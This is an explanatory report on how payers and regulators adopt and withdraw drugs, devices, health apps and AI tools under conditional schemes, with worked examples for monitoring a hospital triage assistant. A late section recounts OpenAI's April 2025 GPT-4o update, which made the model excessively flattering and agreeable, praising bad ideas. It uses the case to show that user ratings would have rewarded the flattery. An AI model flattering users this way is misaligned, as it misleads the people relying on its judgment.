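In 2002 NICE decided not to recommend four drugs for multiple sclerosis (three beta interferons and glatiramer acetate). Straight Statistics' *Desperate Hubris* describes the pressure that followed from patients, doctors and the media. The Department of Health then agreed to pay for the drugs, on condition that the price would fall if a ten-year study showed them doing worse than the companies had predicted.

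*The Multiple Sclerosis Risk Sharing Scheme Monitoring Study* reports that 71 centres enrolled 5,560 patients, and that annual reviews were available for 88 per cent of those who had been in the study for at least a year. Prices were to be reviewed every two years, but Healthcare in Europe's *Multiple Sclerosis drugs scheme ‘a costly failure’* reports that the first analysis came only in 2009. Patients had done much worse than predicted. According to Straight Statistics' *NHS nil, Drug Industry 5*, the agreement would have required the companies to pay the NHS to use their drugs. The scheme's scientific advisers called any repricing "premature", and the NHS went on paying close to the full price.

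Critics in the *BMJ* estimated in 2010 that the scheme cost about £50 million a year and that an assessment after two years could have saved £250 million. This saving equals five years of the scheme's full cost, so the estimate assumes that the NHS would have stopped paying altogether.

Later results were much better. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Interferon beta and glatiramer acetate are cost-effective treatments for multiple sclerosis* reports that by 2015, with six years of data, researchers had concluded that the drugs slowed disability progression by 24 to 40 per cent and were cost-effective over 20 years. Palace, Duddy and colleagues published the ten-year results in *Assessing the long-term effectiveness of interferon-beta and glatiramer acetate in multiple sclerosis* (2018). According to Marques Lopes's summary, *DMTs Are Cost-Effective and Help to Slow MS Progression* (2018), the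 drugs were still cost-effective, but their benefit waned over time.

On this evidence, stopping in 2009 would have been a mistake. But the scheme had no untreated group, so researchers judged the drugs against a model of how the disease had progressed in earlier patients. Between the first analysis and the 2015 results, they changed which patient records the model was based on. If the later model is wrong, the NHS may still have overpaid for a decade.

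The advisers could have cut the price in 2009, as the agreement allowed, and raised it again when the results improved. That would have been reasonable under either view. Patients would have kept their drugs, and the companies would have carried more of the risk, which was the purpose of the scheme.

### The Dutch proposal on Pompe and Fabry drugs

Pompe disease weakens the muscles, including those used for breathing, and Fabry disease damages the kidneys, heart and nerves. Each results from a missing enzyme that drugs can replace. The Netherlands paid for these drugs under its earlier conditional scheme for expensive hospital medicines.

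In July 2012 the Dutch broadcaster NOS obtained a draft from the health insurance board, which advised the government on coverage. The board proposed to stop paying for the treatment of Fabry disease and of the non-classic form of Pompe disease, which usually appears after infancy. Treatment cost about €200,000 a year for a Fabry patient and €400,000 to €700,000 for a Pompe patient. The board estimated the cost per QALY at about €3.3 million for Fabry disease and up to €15 million for non-classic Pompe disease. An earlier Dutch advisory report had suggested a ceiling of €80,000 per QALY for the most serious conditions.

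Patients told their stories on television and politicians objected. The government kept paying, and the health minister negotiated lower prices. The discounts are confidential, but the cost of non-classic Pompe treatment almost certainly stayed far above the suggested ceiling of €80,000, since reaching it from €15 million would have taken a cut of more than 99 per cent.

Some people would defend the outcome because a society may reasonably decide to pay more for people with rare, severe diseases and no alternative. A ceiling on the cost of a QALY doesn't account for this. If a payer accepts a higher limit for these patients, it should state that limit before starting a scheme, because otherwise no result could lead it to stop.

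### Bevacizumab for breast cancer

In 2011 the FDA, the American regulator, revoked its approval of bevacizumab (Avastin) for advanced breast cancer. It had approved the drug for this use in February 2008, on condition that further trials confirmed the benefit. In the original trial, adding the drug to chemotherapy delayed the cancer's growth by a median of about five and a half months. Two later trials found much shorter delays. None of the three showed that patients lived longer, and the drug had serious side effects.

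The FDA's advisers voted 12 to 1 against this use in July 2010, and in December the agency proposed revoking its approval. The manufacturer, Genentech, appealed, and patients pleaded for the drug at a two-day public hearing. The FDA's commissioner revoked the approval on 18 November 2011, three years and nine months after the agency had granted it.

Doctors could still prescribe bevacizumab for breast cancer, because it remained on sale for other cancers. Medicare said it would continue to pay for it, and an influential American treatment guideline kept the drug as an option. Even so, Conti, Dusetzina and colleagues (2013), in *The impact of emerging safety and effectiveness evidence on the use of physician-administered drugs*, found that its use for breast cancer fell by about two-thirds. Much of the fall came before the formal revocation, so doctors were evidently responding to the evidence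 and the public argument about it as well as to the revocation itself.

### What happens when a confirmatory trial fails

The FDA approved bevacizumab for breast cancer through its accelerated approval programme. Since 1992 the agency has allowed some drugs for serious diseases onto the market based on early signs, such as shrinking tumours, on the condition that the company then runs a trial to confirm that patients benefit. The FDA is a regulator, not a payer, but its record helps with the inference problem because researchers can identify the drugs whose trials failed and see what happened to them.

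*Regulatory and clinical consequences of negative confirmatory trials of accelerated approval cancer drugs* (Gyawali, Rome and Kesselheim, 2021) identified 18 approved uses, across ten cancer drugs, that had failed their confirmatory trials. Manufacturers had withdrawn 11, and the FDA had revoked approval for one, bevacizumab for breast cancer. The other six remained approved.

Two-thirds of the 18 approvals with bad results were reversed. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 84 per cent. The two-thirds figure is still far more informative than the fact that European payers kept 22 of 24 devices.

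The hospital board can use a figure like this to decide how confident it must be in the assistant before releasing it. In the first example, it needed to be 75 per cent confident if it would never withdraw a bad assistant, and about 43 per cent confident if it always would. If it would withdraw a bad assistant only two times in three, it would need to be 60 per cent confident.

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 accelerated approvals granted from 2013 to 2017. After a median of 6.3 years, the FDA had converted 29 (63 per cent) to regular approval, ten (22 per cent) had been withdrawn and seven were still pending. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 (43 per cent), so the FDA must have converted at least nine without that evidence, often because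 the drug delayed the cancer's growth. Whether those were bad adoptions depends on how much such a delay is worth to patients if it may not lengthen their lives.

More recent figures show that withdrawal can be slow. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* counts 31 American cancer approvals withdrawn by the end of August 2025. The 23 that rested on trials without a comparison group were withdrawn five years after approval on average, with a range of 1.3 to 10.1 years. Another 67 approvals were still awaiting confirmation, and 18 (27 per cent) had passed their deadline. If withdrawing a bad triage assistant took that long, a typical one would already have reached the end of its three-year life.

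Late confirmatory results may be a sign that a drug has little benefit or has safety problems. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 cancer approvals that the FDA had converted to full approval by August 2024. Drugs with a low expected benefit or safety concerns at the start took longer to convert, and those that showed a large benefit in the confirmatory trial converted faster.

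Suppose the same is true of AI suppliers, so that 80 per cent of studies on good triage assistants finish on time but only 40 per cent of studies on bad ones do. If the board initially puts the chance that its assistant is bad at 20 per cent, a late study raises that chance to 43 per cent. On the board's figures, it should use the assistant only if the chance is below a third, so a missed deadline could justify suspending the assistant before any results arrive.

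### The 2022 reform

Congress changed the accelerated approval rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. Companies must report on the trial's progress about every six months, and the agency has a quicker procedure for withdrawing approval.

The FDA first used that procedure against melphalan flufenamide (Pepaxto), a bone marrow cancer drug. The agency approved it in February 2021, and the confirmatory trial then suggested that patients taking it might die sooner. The FDA formally proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and completed it seven months later, in February 2024. Under the old rules, Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, had stayed on the market for two and a half years after the FDA proposed withdrawing it in October 2020.

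Pepaxto is a weak test of the reform, however, because its manufacturer had already stopped selling it in the United States. Withdrawals were also speeding up before the new law. Six of the 11 voluntary withdrawals that Gyawali and colleagues counted took place in 2021, when the FDA publicly reviewed approvals whose trials had disappointing results. Liu and colleagues found that the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the decade they studied. The law had not ended late trials by August 2025, when 18 approvals were overdue, though some of those approvals may predate it.

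### Why payers and regulators hesitate

The people who lose from a withdrawal are easier to identify than the people who gain. The Independent's *Fury over decision to axe 'last hope' cancer treatment from NHS* is typical of how the public hears about a decision like the one on Tecartus. If every £20,000 of NHS spending buys one QALY elsewhere, as in the example by Walker and colleagues, a course of Tecartus at list price displaces about 16 QALYs of other care. The patients who would have received that care do not know that they are the ones affected, so they cannot appeal.

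Ministers face the same imbalance. The British government set up the multiple sclerosis scheme to end a public argument, and a price cut that drove the companies away would have restarted it. Manufacturers have a more direct reason to resist withdrawal, since it ends their sales. Genentech and Gilead both appealed, and Federici and colleagues list legal challenges from companies and patients among the obstacles to withdrawing a device. Implants are also harder to withdraw because a surgeon may have to operate again to remove one.

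When results are ambiguous, payers tend to keep doing what they are already doing. In 2002 NICE did not recommend the multiple sclerosis drugs because the evidence did not show that they were worth their price. Once the NHS had adopted them, the scheme's advisers declined in 2009 to change the price because the evidence did not yet show what it should be. Regulators can also reach different conclusions from similar evidence. European regulators considered much the same trials of bevacizumab as the FDA but continued to allow the drug for breast cancer alongside one type of chemotherapy.

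Doctors can also keep using a treatment after an official decision against it. Gyawali and colleagues found that a leading American guideline still strongly endorsed eight uses of drugs that had failed their confirmatory trials, in some cases after the approval had been withdrawn.

Few patients would know whether a triage assistant had helped or harmed them, so the public would probably resist its withdrawal less, but the board might also come under less pressure to withdraw it. Resistance would be more likely to come from the supplier and from nurses who had built their routines around the assistant.

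### Price cuts and narrower use

A payer that is unwilling to stop funding a drug can sometimes restrict its use instead. *Bridging the Uncertainty* found that five drugs left the Cancer Drugs Fund with a narrower use than they had on entry, while one was refused outright. Vidisheva and colleagues report 13 of 33, but they compared NICE's recommendation with the full licensed use, so some of those restrictions could have been in place from the start.

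Narrowing a drug's use does not always mean that the evidence was bad. Of the three cases Kang and Cairns found, one reflected a change in the licence and two reflected changes in which treatments patients had already received. But European regulators did narrow bevacizumab's use in response to results. They stopped recommending it with the chemotherapy drug docetaxel for breast cancer but kept the combination with paclitaxel, for which the evidence was stronger.

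A good substitute makes full withdrawal easier. When NICE reappraised the multiple sclerosis drugs in 2018, it rejected Betaferon, a brand of interferon, but recommended Extavia, a cheaper brand of the same drug, so new patients could still get the treatment. Even without a substitute, a payer can limit the damage by closing a scheme to new patients, as the Dutch did with ataluren before the European regulator's findings ended the drug's funding.

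Price cuts help when a product works but costs too much, which was the complaint about most of the drugs in these British and Dutch disputes. If the triage assistant sent patients with heart attacks to the back of the queue, the board would instead have to restrict it to cases it handles safely or switch it off.

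## Conditional payment for medical software and AI

The record of drugs and devices may be a poor guide to software, because switching off a triage assistant doesn't require surgery, as removing an implant can. Germany, England and France each have a scheme that can give patients access to medical software while its makers gather evidence. Germany's has run long enough to show how often makers produce that evidence and what happens when they don't.

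### Germany's fast track for health apps

Since 2020, German doctors and psychotherapists have been able to prescribe digital health applications (DiGA), which are medical apps and browser programs for conditions such as depression, obesity and tinnitus. Public health insurers must pay for any app on a list kept by BfArM, the federal agency for drugs and medical devices. According to GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the insurers' national association, BfArM takes three months to assess each app. It checks data protection, technical quality and ease of use, and whether the app has a positive effect on care. That effect can be a medical benefit or an improvement in care that matters to patients.

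An app in a low risk class can join the list before its maker has proved any such effect. Patients with the right condition can then use it while the maker runs a study, which makes this approval with research (AWR). The maker has 12 months to produce the proof, or 24 at most, after which BfArM should remove the app. Makers of apps in a higher risk class must provide the proof first.

Makers set their own prices for the first year, subject to caps on some apps. A negotiated price applies from the thirteenth month, but insurers cannot negotiate it until the trial is over, so they keep paying the maker's price and the maker later refunds the difference. For the 40 apps with a settled price, the average price, usually for 90 days of use, fell from €552 to €227. If BfArM removes an app, its price from the thirteenth month is almost always set to zero, so the maker keeps the first year's money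 but must refund everything it received after that.

By the end of 2025, BfArM had listed 74 apps.

| Route | Apps |
|---|---|
| Permanent from the start | 14 |
| Provisional, later made permanent | 34 |
| Provisional, later removed | 16 |
| Provisional, still on trial | 10 |

BfArM therefore removed 16 of the 50 apps that had finished their trials and narrowed the scope of about one in five of the 34 that it kept. By comparison, European payers reversed coverage of at most two out of 24 devices. Perhaps more of the apps were bad, but the German rules also make removal the default when a maker can't prove a benefit, so officials don't have to make a case for it.

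Some of the 16 may have been good apps with weak studies. BVMed, which represents medical technology companies, calls the insurers' conclusions one-sided and suggests that opaque or very demanding requirements may be part of the explanation.

The trials lasted 20 months on average. Only four of the 34 apps that became permanent did so within 12 months, and half took 24 months or more. Medicare was much slower, taking four to 12 years to lift its evidence requirements. A 20-month study of the triage assistant would still repay its cost, since it falls within the limit of about 31 months.

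Removal can be delayed even when it is the default. BfArM provisionally listed sinCephalea, an app to prevent migraines, in October 2022 and removed it 24 months later because it saw no proof of benefit. A court then ordered the agency to relist it while the case continued. The maker entered insolvency proceedings in February 2025, but the app stayed on the list, at €690 a prescription, until another court decision led to its removal in January 2026. The insurers could lose more than €10 million in refunds.

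### What the trial periods cost

The insurers spent €401 million on DiGA between September 2020 and the end of 2025. According to GKV-Spitzenverband, about €205 million of that went to apps in their first two years, before negotiated prices took effect. At the average negotiated price, the same use would have cost €86 million. Of the €119 million difference, makers should refund €63 million and can keep €56 million.

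Insurers cannot reclaim the €7.5 million they spent on the 16 removed apps in the apps' first years. More than €25 million in refunds on removed apps is also in doubt, and nine makers have declared insolvency. If none of those refunds were paid, the removed apps would have cost the insurers about €33 million, or 8 per cent of their total spending on DiGA. A hospital board that relies on a refund clause should check that the supplier could pay, since a company whose only product has just failed may have no money left.

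GKV-Spitzenverband wants parliament to abolish provisional listing, and AOK-Bundesverband's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2026) calls for the same. Both organisations represent the insurers that pay for the apps, but their own figures support changing the pricing rules more strongly than abolishing provisional listing. Insurers lost far more to high first-year prices than to the first-year costs of apps that failed, and parliament could limit those prices without ending the trials.

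### Why France refused apps that Germany accepted

France copied the idea of early payment but has used it very differently. The *Fiche synthétique PECAN*, from the French digital health agency (ANS), describes a non-renewable flat payment for one year before ordinary reimbursement. To qualify, a company must convince a committee of HAS, the national health authority, that early data suggest a real advance and that the company can supply the remaining evidence in time.

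By March 2026, the committee had given unfavourable opinions on all six therapeutic apps that had applied, according to mind Health's *Les thérapies numériques entre espoirs et désillusions* (2026). At least one of the six had sought ordinary reimbursement instead of the early scheme. Products that let clinicians monitor patients remotely have done much better. One, Continuum+ Connect, received a year of cover from September 2024, according to AP-HP's *Arrêté du 10 septembre 2024 relatif à la prise en charge anticipée* (2024).

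Three of the six rejected apps have permanent listings in Germany. One is Somnio, an insomnia program whose French distributor cites five randomised trials and more than 50,000 German patients. Either BfArM accepts evidence that is too weak or the French committee rejects useful products, and outsiders can't easily tell which. HAS publishes its refusals with reasons, but BfArM publishes nothing about the apps it rejects.

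The one-year term probably makes refusals more likely. The head of the French committee and the HAS official in charge of digital health both consider it too short, and German experience supports them, since few apps there finished a trial in 12 months. Because the committee must judge whether a company can deliver its evidence on time, a tight deadline can lead it to reject a product whose maker would have proved its value given two years. One German company, Kranus, left France after being refused. HAS's *Rapport d'activité 2024 de la CNEDiMTS* (2025) records no increase in applications to its early-access schemes in 2024 and proposes reviewing the schemes.

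### NICE's early value assessments

In England, NICE began early value assessments in 2022 for promising technologies that lack the evidence for a normal recommendation. Its committee can recommend using a technology while research continues or using it only in research, but hospitals decide whether to buy it.

NICE allowed hospitals to use four software products that look for broken bones on X-rays (BoneView, RBfracture, Rayvolve and TechCare Alert) and limited a fifth to research. None of the studies available to its committee reported how using the software affected patients. The committee still thought the software might reduce missed fractures without adding wrong diagnoses, according to NICE's draft.

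NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025) gives the companies two years to produce evidence and requires them to confirm each year that the work is on track. If they don't, NICE may withdraw the guidance. After the two years, they submit their results, and NICE decides whether the tools should be used routinely.

In 2023, NICE had also let hospitals use AI that outlines organs and tumours for radiotherapy while evidence was gathered, but limited AI that reads chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer to research. One good reason to treat them differently is that mistakes in the outlines would be caught sooner, because clinicians check and correct them before treatment starts. In urgent care, a radiologist reviews the X-ray after the first reading and may catch a missed fracture. But a patient with lung cancer whose chest X-ray wrongly looks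 normal may go home and not return for months. The triage assistant is more like the chest X-ray software in this respect, unless a nurse independently checks the patients it sends to the back of the queue.

These assessments have not yet shown whether NICE would reverse a recommendation. NICE last reviewed the fracture guidance in January 2025 (NICE, 2025), and the recommendations had not changed by June 2026, but the companies' evidence is not due until January 2027. NICE's page on the 2023 chest X-ray recommendations shows that they had not changed by May 2026 either.

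NICE promises to review any of its guidance if new evidence is likely to change it. A company that sends no evidence might therefore never trigger a review, although NICE could still withdraw the fracture guidance for breach of its conditions. In Germany, an app whose maker sent no evidence should lose its place on the list without anyone having to reopen the case.

### Updates during a study

If a supplier updates its software during a study, the board has to decide how much of the result still applies.

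In the earlier example with a range of outcomes, a perfect study of the assistant was worth about £910,000 a year. Suppose the supplier replaces the assistant with a new version just as the study ends, and the board was equally uncertain about both versions before the study. The study's remaining value depends on the correlation between the two versions' gains, which is 1 if the old result carries over completely and 0 if it provides no information about the new version. At a correlation of 0.8, the value falls to about £540,000 a year, and at 0.5 to about £130,000. It falls this sharply because a lower correlation makes the study much less likely to change the board's decision.

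Freezing the assistant until the study ends would deny patients improvements and might leave the hospitals without security fixes, so it is often better to agree in advance which changes are small enough that the existing evidence still applies and which require a new study. Without such an agreement, a supplier can answer every bad result by claiming that it has already fixed the fault. A drug company cannot make that claim, so in this respect the drug record gives too optimistic a picture of how conditional payment would work for software.

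Some software tests also cost very little to repeat. A hospital can store several thousand X-rays with confirmed diagnoses and run each new version on them overnight, as long as the company has not trained the software on those images. A new drug can't be tested on past patients in this way. The drug record is therefore too pessimistic a guide to questions of accuracy, though stored images can't show how doctors will respond to a new version when they are tired.

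### Usage data and comparison groups

An app can easily record every login, and payers may be inclined to treat those records as evidence of health. German officials plan to require DiGA makers to report how long and how often patients use their apps, as well as patients' satisfaction and self-rated health. GKV-Spitzenverband reports that insurers and makers disagree on most other issues, but both expect this requirement to add paperwork without providing useful information.

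Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Digitalverband warnt vor neuen DiGA-Abschlägen* (2026) describes a proposal from October to go further and cut an app's payment by the share of users who quit within 28 days. If a fifth quit, the maker would lose a fifth of its payment. The makers' association objects that some patients reach their goal quickly and others stop because they go into hospital. The association has a financial interest, but its objection is sound. A tinnitus app that works may help people forget about their tinnitus, so they no longer have a reason to open it. Paying for continued use would also reward makers for holding patients' attention whether or not their health improved.

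German prescriptions don't state a diagnosis, so insurers' billing data can't show whether a patient had the condition the app treats. Counting how often nurses accept the triage assistant's advice would be a similar mistake. That figure could rise because the advice is good or because the nurses have stopped checking it. Conditional drug schemes often collected the wrong data too, but software makes it easier to collect a lot of it and mistake this for monitoring.

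The makers of all the permanently listed DiGA apps submitted randomised trials, according to the *DiGA-Report 2025* (2026) from the makers' association, Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung. The comparison groups in these trials make them better evidence than much of what came from the Cancer Drugs Fund, where NHS records usually covered only patients on the new drug. But patients generally know whether they have been given an app, and many of these apps are judged on patients' own reports of their mood, sleep or pain. People who expected help may report improvement even if the app did little, while those left waiting for it may report less. Drug trials avoid much of this problem by using a dummy pill, but convincing dummy apps are harder to make.

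A much better comparison is possible for AI that reads images. The same doctor can read the same X-ray with and without the software, some weeks apart, and researchers can check both readings against the confirmed diagnosis. NICE's *Consultation comments and responses* includes a complaint that industry-sponsored studies reported better results than others, and a request for independent evaluation. NICE replied that its guidance already calls for research on readings with and without AI. That is the right comparison, but the question of who should run the study remains open, and the companies are still responsible for submitting the evidence.

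### Switching software off

Germany's removals suggest that software is easier to withdraw than the experience with drugs would imply. Most apps are prescribed for 90 days and 83 per cent of patients never renew, so a payer can close an app to new patients and let existing users finish. The removed apps also had few users compared with the most popular ones, and there were often other apps for the same condition. Nobody had to take away a patient's only treatment for a fatal disease, as the Dutch insurers would have had to with the Pompe drugs.

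Not all of these advantages carry over to the triage assistant. A hospital uses it continuously, so it has no natural stopping point like the end of a course of treatment, and staff may have reorganised their work around it. The German default would be easier to copy. The board could write into the contract that the assistant is switched off on a fixed date unless the supplier has delivered the agreed evidence.

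Such a clause could also remove a good product. On the board's original figures, switching the assistant off after three months only because a study had stalled would lose £11 million of expected benefit over the rest of the assistant's life. The clause makes sense if it gives the supplier a strong reason to finish the study, or if a missed deadline is itself a sign that the assistant is bad. It makes less sense if the hospital caused the delay, for example by withholding patient records the supplier needed, so the contract should then extend the deadline by the length of the delay.

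## What monitoring needs in order to change a decision

A contract can make a supplier deliver evidence on time, but someone still has to act on it. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito prove that evaluation has no value to a company that cannot repair its system or has decided on its repairs in advance.

Monitoring also depends on the board's willingness to withdraw the system if the results call for it. On the hospital board's figures, releasing the triage assistant alongside a study was better than testing first only if the study had at least an 85 per cent chance of giving a usable answer, assuming the board would always act on it. If the chance of a usable answer is 90 per cent and the chance that the board would act on it is also 90 per cent, the combined chance is 81 per cent, so the board should test first.

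Extra capacity for repairs can make evaluation more valuable or less. Suppose the assistant has one of two equally likely faults, which will cost £10 million if nobody fixes it, and each repair costs £1 million. Evaluation is worth nothing to a supplier that can't make any repairs. A supplier that can make only one would gain £4 million on average by guessing and £9 million by knowing which fault the assistant has, so evaluation is worth £5 million. A supplier that can make both would gain £8 million without knowing which fault it has, so evaluation is worth only the £1 million saved by skipping the unnecessary repair.

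### How often to evaluate

An evaluation also loses value as it ages, because the system, its settings and its users can all change. Zhang and Esposito treat reliability as something that drifts at random, and they derive a rule for how often to measure it. Let c be the cost of evaluating one batch of cases. Let q be the drift rate, meaning the variance that each week adds to the company's uncertainty. Let k be the loss weight, which is the weekly cost of misjudging reliability by one unit. The cost rises with the square of the error, so an error half as large costs a quarter as much. Evaluating every h weeks then costs, per week,

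c / h + k × q × h / 2,

plus a small amount for chance error within each batch. Longer gaps save money on evaluation but leave the company relying on older information. The total is lowest when

h* = √(2c / (k × q)).

Suppose clinicians charge £6,000 to review 300 of the triage assistant's cases. Let one unit of reliability be one standard deviation of the scores for individual cases, and suppose misjudging reliability by one unit costs £100,000 a week. If the assistant drifts as fast as the agent Zhang and Esposito studied, q is about 0.0074, and the best interval is √(12,000 / 740), or about four weeks.

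| Weeks between reviews | Weekly cost of reviews | Weekly cost of outdated information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £6,000 | £370 | £6,370 |
| 4 | £1,500 | £1,480 | £2,980 |
| 12 | £500 | £4,440 | £4,940 |

The board doesn't need to know the drift rate, q, precisely. The top of the study's 95 per cent confidence interval for q is about 19 times the bottom, but the best time between reviews depends on the square root of q, so it ranges only from two to eight weeks. Reviewing every four weeks would cost at most about 30 per cent more than the best schedule, wherever in that range it falls.

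The formula assumes that the company can make any repair it wants as soon as it sees the results. Monthly reviews are much less useful if the supplier changes the assistant only twice a year, unless the board is willing to switch it off between changes.

### What 2,611 job interviews showed

Zhang and Esposito's data come from Zara, an AI agent that interviews job applicants by voice and video for the recruitment company micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers watched 2,611 recordings in 14 batches and scored them on nine aspects of the interview, such as delays, interruptions and audio quality.

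An interview's score depended far more on who reviewed it than on when it took place. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. The stricter one joined in May, while the agent was improving, so the average score barely moved. After adjusting for the reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that the average had risen by 0.53 standard deviations. A more lenient new reviewer could hide a decline in the same way. To prevent this, a company can keep at least one reviewer the same across all batches and have two reviewers score the same part of each batch. If it uses an AI model as a judge, it should treat each new version as a new reviewer.

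The stricter reviewer gave lower checklist scores but flagged critical failures in only 2 per cent of interviews, compared with 5 per cent for the lenient reviewer, so subtracting a fixed amount from the lenient reviewer's scores would not have been enough to reconcile the two. Around an update in April, the agent's average score rose by 0.20 standard deviations, but the share of interviews with a critical failure also rose, by 4.7 percentage points. A hospital board should therefore set a separate limit for critical failures.

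A measurement of the agent's reliability stayed useful for about five weeks, after which the company's uncertainty would have been as large as the biggest change it saw around any update. With only 14 batches, the true period could be anywhere from one to 21 weeks. The score also moved in a few jumps instead of drifting steadily. The largest jump came around the end of May, seven weeks after the last update, and nothing in the company's change log explains it. The company may have changed a setting without logging it, the outside supplier may have altered the underlying model, or the applicants may have been different. A hospital that evaluated its assistant only after announced updates would miss a change like this.

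The study cannot show that evaluation made the agent better. The company evaluated the agent throughout, so there was no period without evaluation to compare with, and the change log contains no reference to an evaluation finding. Of the changes, 63 per cent came within a week of an evaluation report, slightly below the 67 per cent expected by chance. That share should have been higher if findings had prompted the changes. This is weak evidence against an effect, because the test would usually have missed one even if a finding had prompted every change.

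Complaints about interviews also fell by about 10 per cent a month relative to complaints about technical problems. This suggests that the agent improved, but does not show why. The reviewers cost $7,806 a month, and in September the company received about 428 fewer complaints than its May pattern would have predicted. If each complaint costs $100 to handle, the programme paid for itself if it caused at least 18 per cent of that reduction. To find out, the company would have needed to record which finding led to each repair and vary how intensively it evaluated the agent.

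### Harm that monitoring misses

Suppose the hospital board starts with one department, which sees 5,000 patients a month. A good assistant would miss an average of 10 emergencies a month, and a bad one would miss 20. If the board initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the assistant is bad, it should switch the assistant off after 16 or more misses in the first month. This rule would stop 84 per cent of bad assistants and only 5 per cent of good ones.

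The rule depends on finding the misses. If staff report only half of them, a bad assistant will lead to about ten reports a month, and the rule will trigger only 5 per cent of the time. Underreporting is likely, because a patient whom the assistant wrongly rates as minor may go home, get worse and visit a different hospital. The board could instead telephone a random sample of low-priority patients a week later. If it reaches 600 and finds no missed emergencies, it can be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate among such patients is below 1 in 200.

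Incident counts are also hard to interpret without knowing how often people use the system. If one hospital reports 12 errors after using the assistant for 60,000 patients, and another reports four after using it for 10,000, the second has twice the error rate despite reporting fewer errors.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* describes this problem in the monitoring of driverless cars. California collected reports of "disengagements", when a car's automated system stops driving or a human takes over. Companies tested on different roads and in different conditions, so a company with fewer disengagements did not necessarily have a safer car. Federal crash reports cover more serious events, but they don't give miles driven, and several reports can describe the same crash. Both sources can alert a regulator to a problem without showing which company is safest.

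The company that runs a system often has the only complete record of how much people use it. Waymo's mileage data, for example, allowed comparisons of crash rates that public crash reports did not. But the company may have an interest in the result, and it can influence which events count and what the system is compared with. The hospital board should therefore secure access to the assistant's full usage logs before signing the contract, and should have someone independent of the supplier analyse them.

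Slow harm can go unnoticed even when the data are complete. Suppose the hospital group misses 100 emergencies a month, and that number grows by 1 per cent a month as nurses lose practice at triage. Chance would move the monthly count up or down by about ten, so nobody comparing one month with the next would see the trend. After two years the group would be missing about 127 a month. The board could detect the rise by comparing each month with a fixed baseline from before the release, although it would need to check whether more patients or sicker ones explained it.

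Monitoring can also miss harm to people who never use the system, such as patients whom the assistant pushes back in the queue. The hospital board can look for this harm by following everyone in the department, but it is much harder to find with a general-purpose model. If somebody uses a chatbot to write a fraudulent email, the developer's logs may show a satisfied user, while the victim complains to a bank that doesn't know which model wrote it.

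### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said a week later that its usual tests had gone well and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. Users soon shared examples of the model praising terrible ideas. OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

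The reversal was fast, but user ratings would not have prompted it. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and people often rate flattering answers highly. A board that monitored only user satisfaction might have concluded that the update was a success.

The new version was also unusually easy to reverse, because anyone could see the problem in a single conversation, the old version was ready to use, and few people had had time to become attached to the new one. Removing the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT later that year was much harder, because many users had come to depend on it.

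The testers' unease was a weak warning, but a similar one was informative in the study of job interviews. While the company was testing changes to its agent before release, reviewers' overall rating fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of ten, although scores on the detailed checklist barely changed. The faulty version never reached applicants, but Zhang and Esposito could not tell whether the ratings were the reason.

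After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the evidence was only qualitative. The hospital board could adopt a more modest rule and delay a release by a week if experienced nurses are seriously uneasy about it. If the assistant is worth £4 million a year on average, each delay would cost about £77,000 in lost benefit, plus the cost of any further testing.

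### Who has the power to act

Walker and colleagues classify health payers by whether they can delay or reopen a decision, influence the price, and ensure that research takes place. A payer that can never reopen a decision should adopt whatever looks worthwhile on average, because it could not act on later evidence. One that can reopen decisions but not ensure research can recommend a study and hope that somebody does it. Walker and colleagues placed NICE roughly in this position in 2012. Approval with research (AWR) is an option only for a payer that can both reopen decisions and ensure research.

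The power to refuse also affects the price, because a manufacturer has no reason to offer a discount to a payer that has to accept any treatment that looks worthwhile.

A hospital board can give these powers away without noticing. If it signs a three-year contract with no right to leave early, it will have to keep paying for the assistant even if monitoring shows that the assistant is dangerous. To keep its powers, the board needs a contract that lets it stop at any time, requires the supplier to provide data and specifies who pays for the study.

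Monitoring also needs staff who can use those powers. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two AI tools in a large public school system. One estimated children's growth from photographs, and the other looked for signs of learning difficulties in recordings of their speech. Both worked well enough for a trial, but neither could be used more widely until the school system settled issues such as data sharing and who would help the children the tools identified. Because human oversight may otherwise exist only in name, the paper recommends checking before release that somebody has the authority to stop or limit a system, that qualified people can review and override its output, and that funding will continue after the pilot.

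### Commitments that can make the later decision bind

A board with the power to withdraw a system may still be reluctant to use that power, as health payers often were. The board can make withdrawal more likely by settling some of the questions before anyone depends on the system.

The most direct way to make monitoring change a decision is to write down in advance which results will lead to which decisions. Drummond, Federici and colleagues (2022), in *Coverage with evidence development for medical devices in Europe*, found only one attempt to do this. Until 2019, Dutch schemes were based on a binding contract, called a covenant, between researchers, health professionals, patient groups and manufacturers. It set out each party's duties and what could happen at the end, including loss of coverage.

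One Dutch scheme covered renal denervation, which treats high blood pressure by destroying nerves around the kidney arteries. The evidence did not meet the legal standard for coverage, and the Netherlands stopped paying for the procedure in 2017. Another Dutch scheme ended with a stroke treatment covered only in specialised hospitals. None of the French and Spanish device schemes that Drummond and colleagues examined ended in withdrawal. But those schemes admitted only devices that officials already expected to be better than the alternatives, so the difference does not prove that covenants work.

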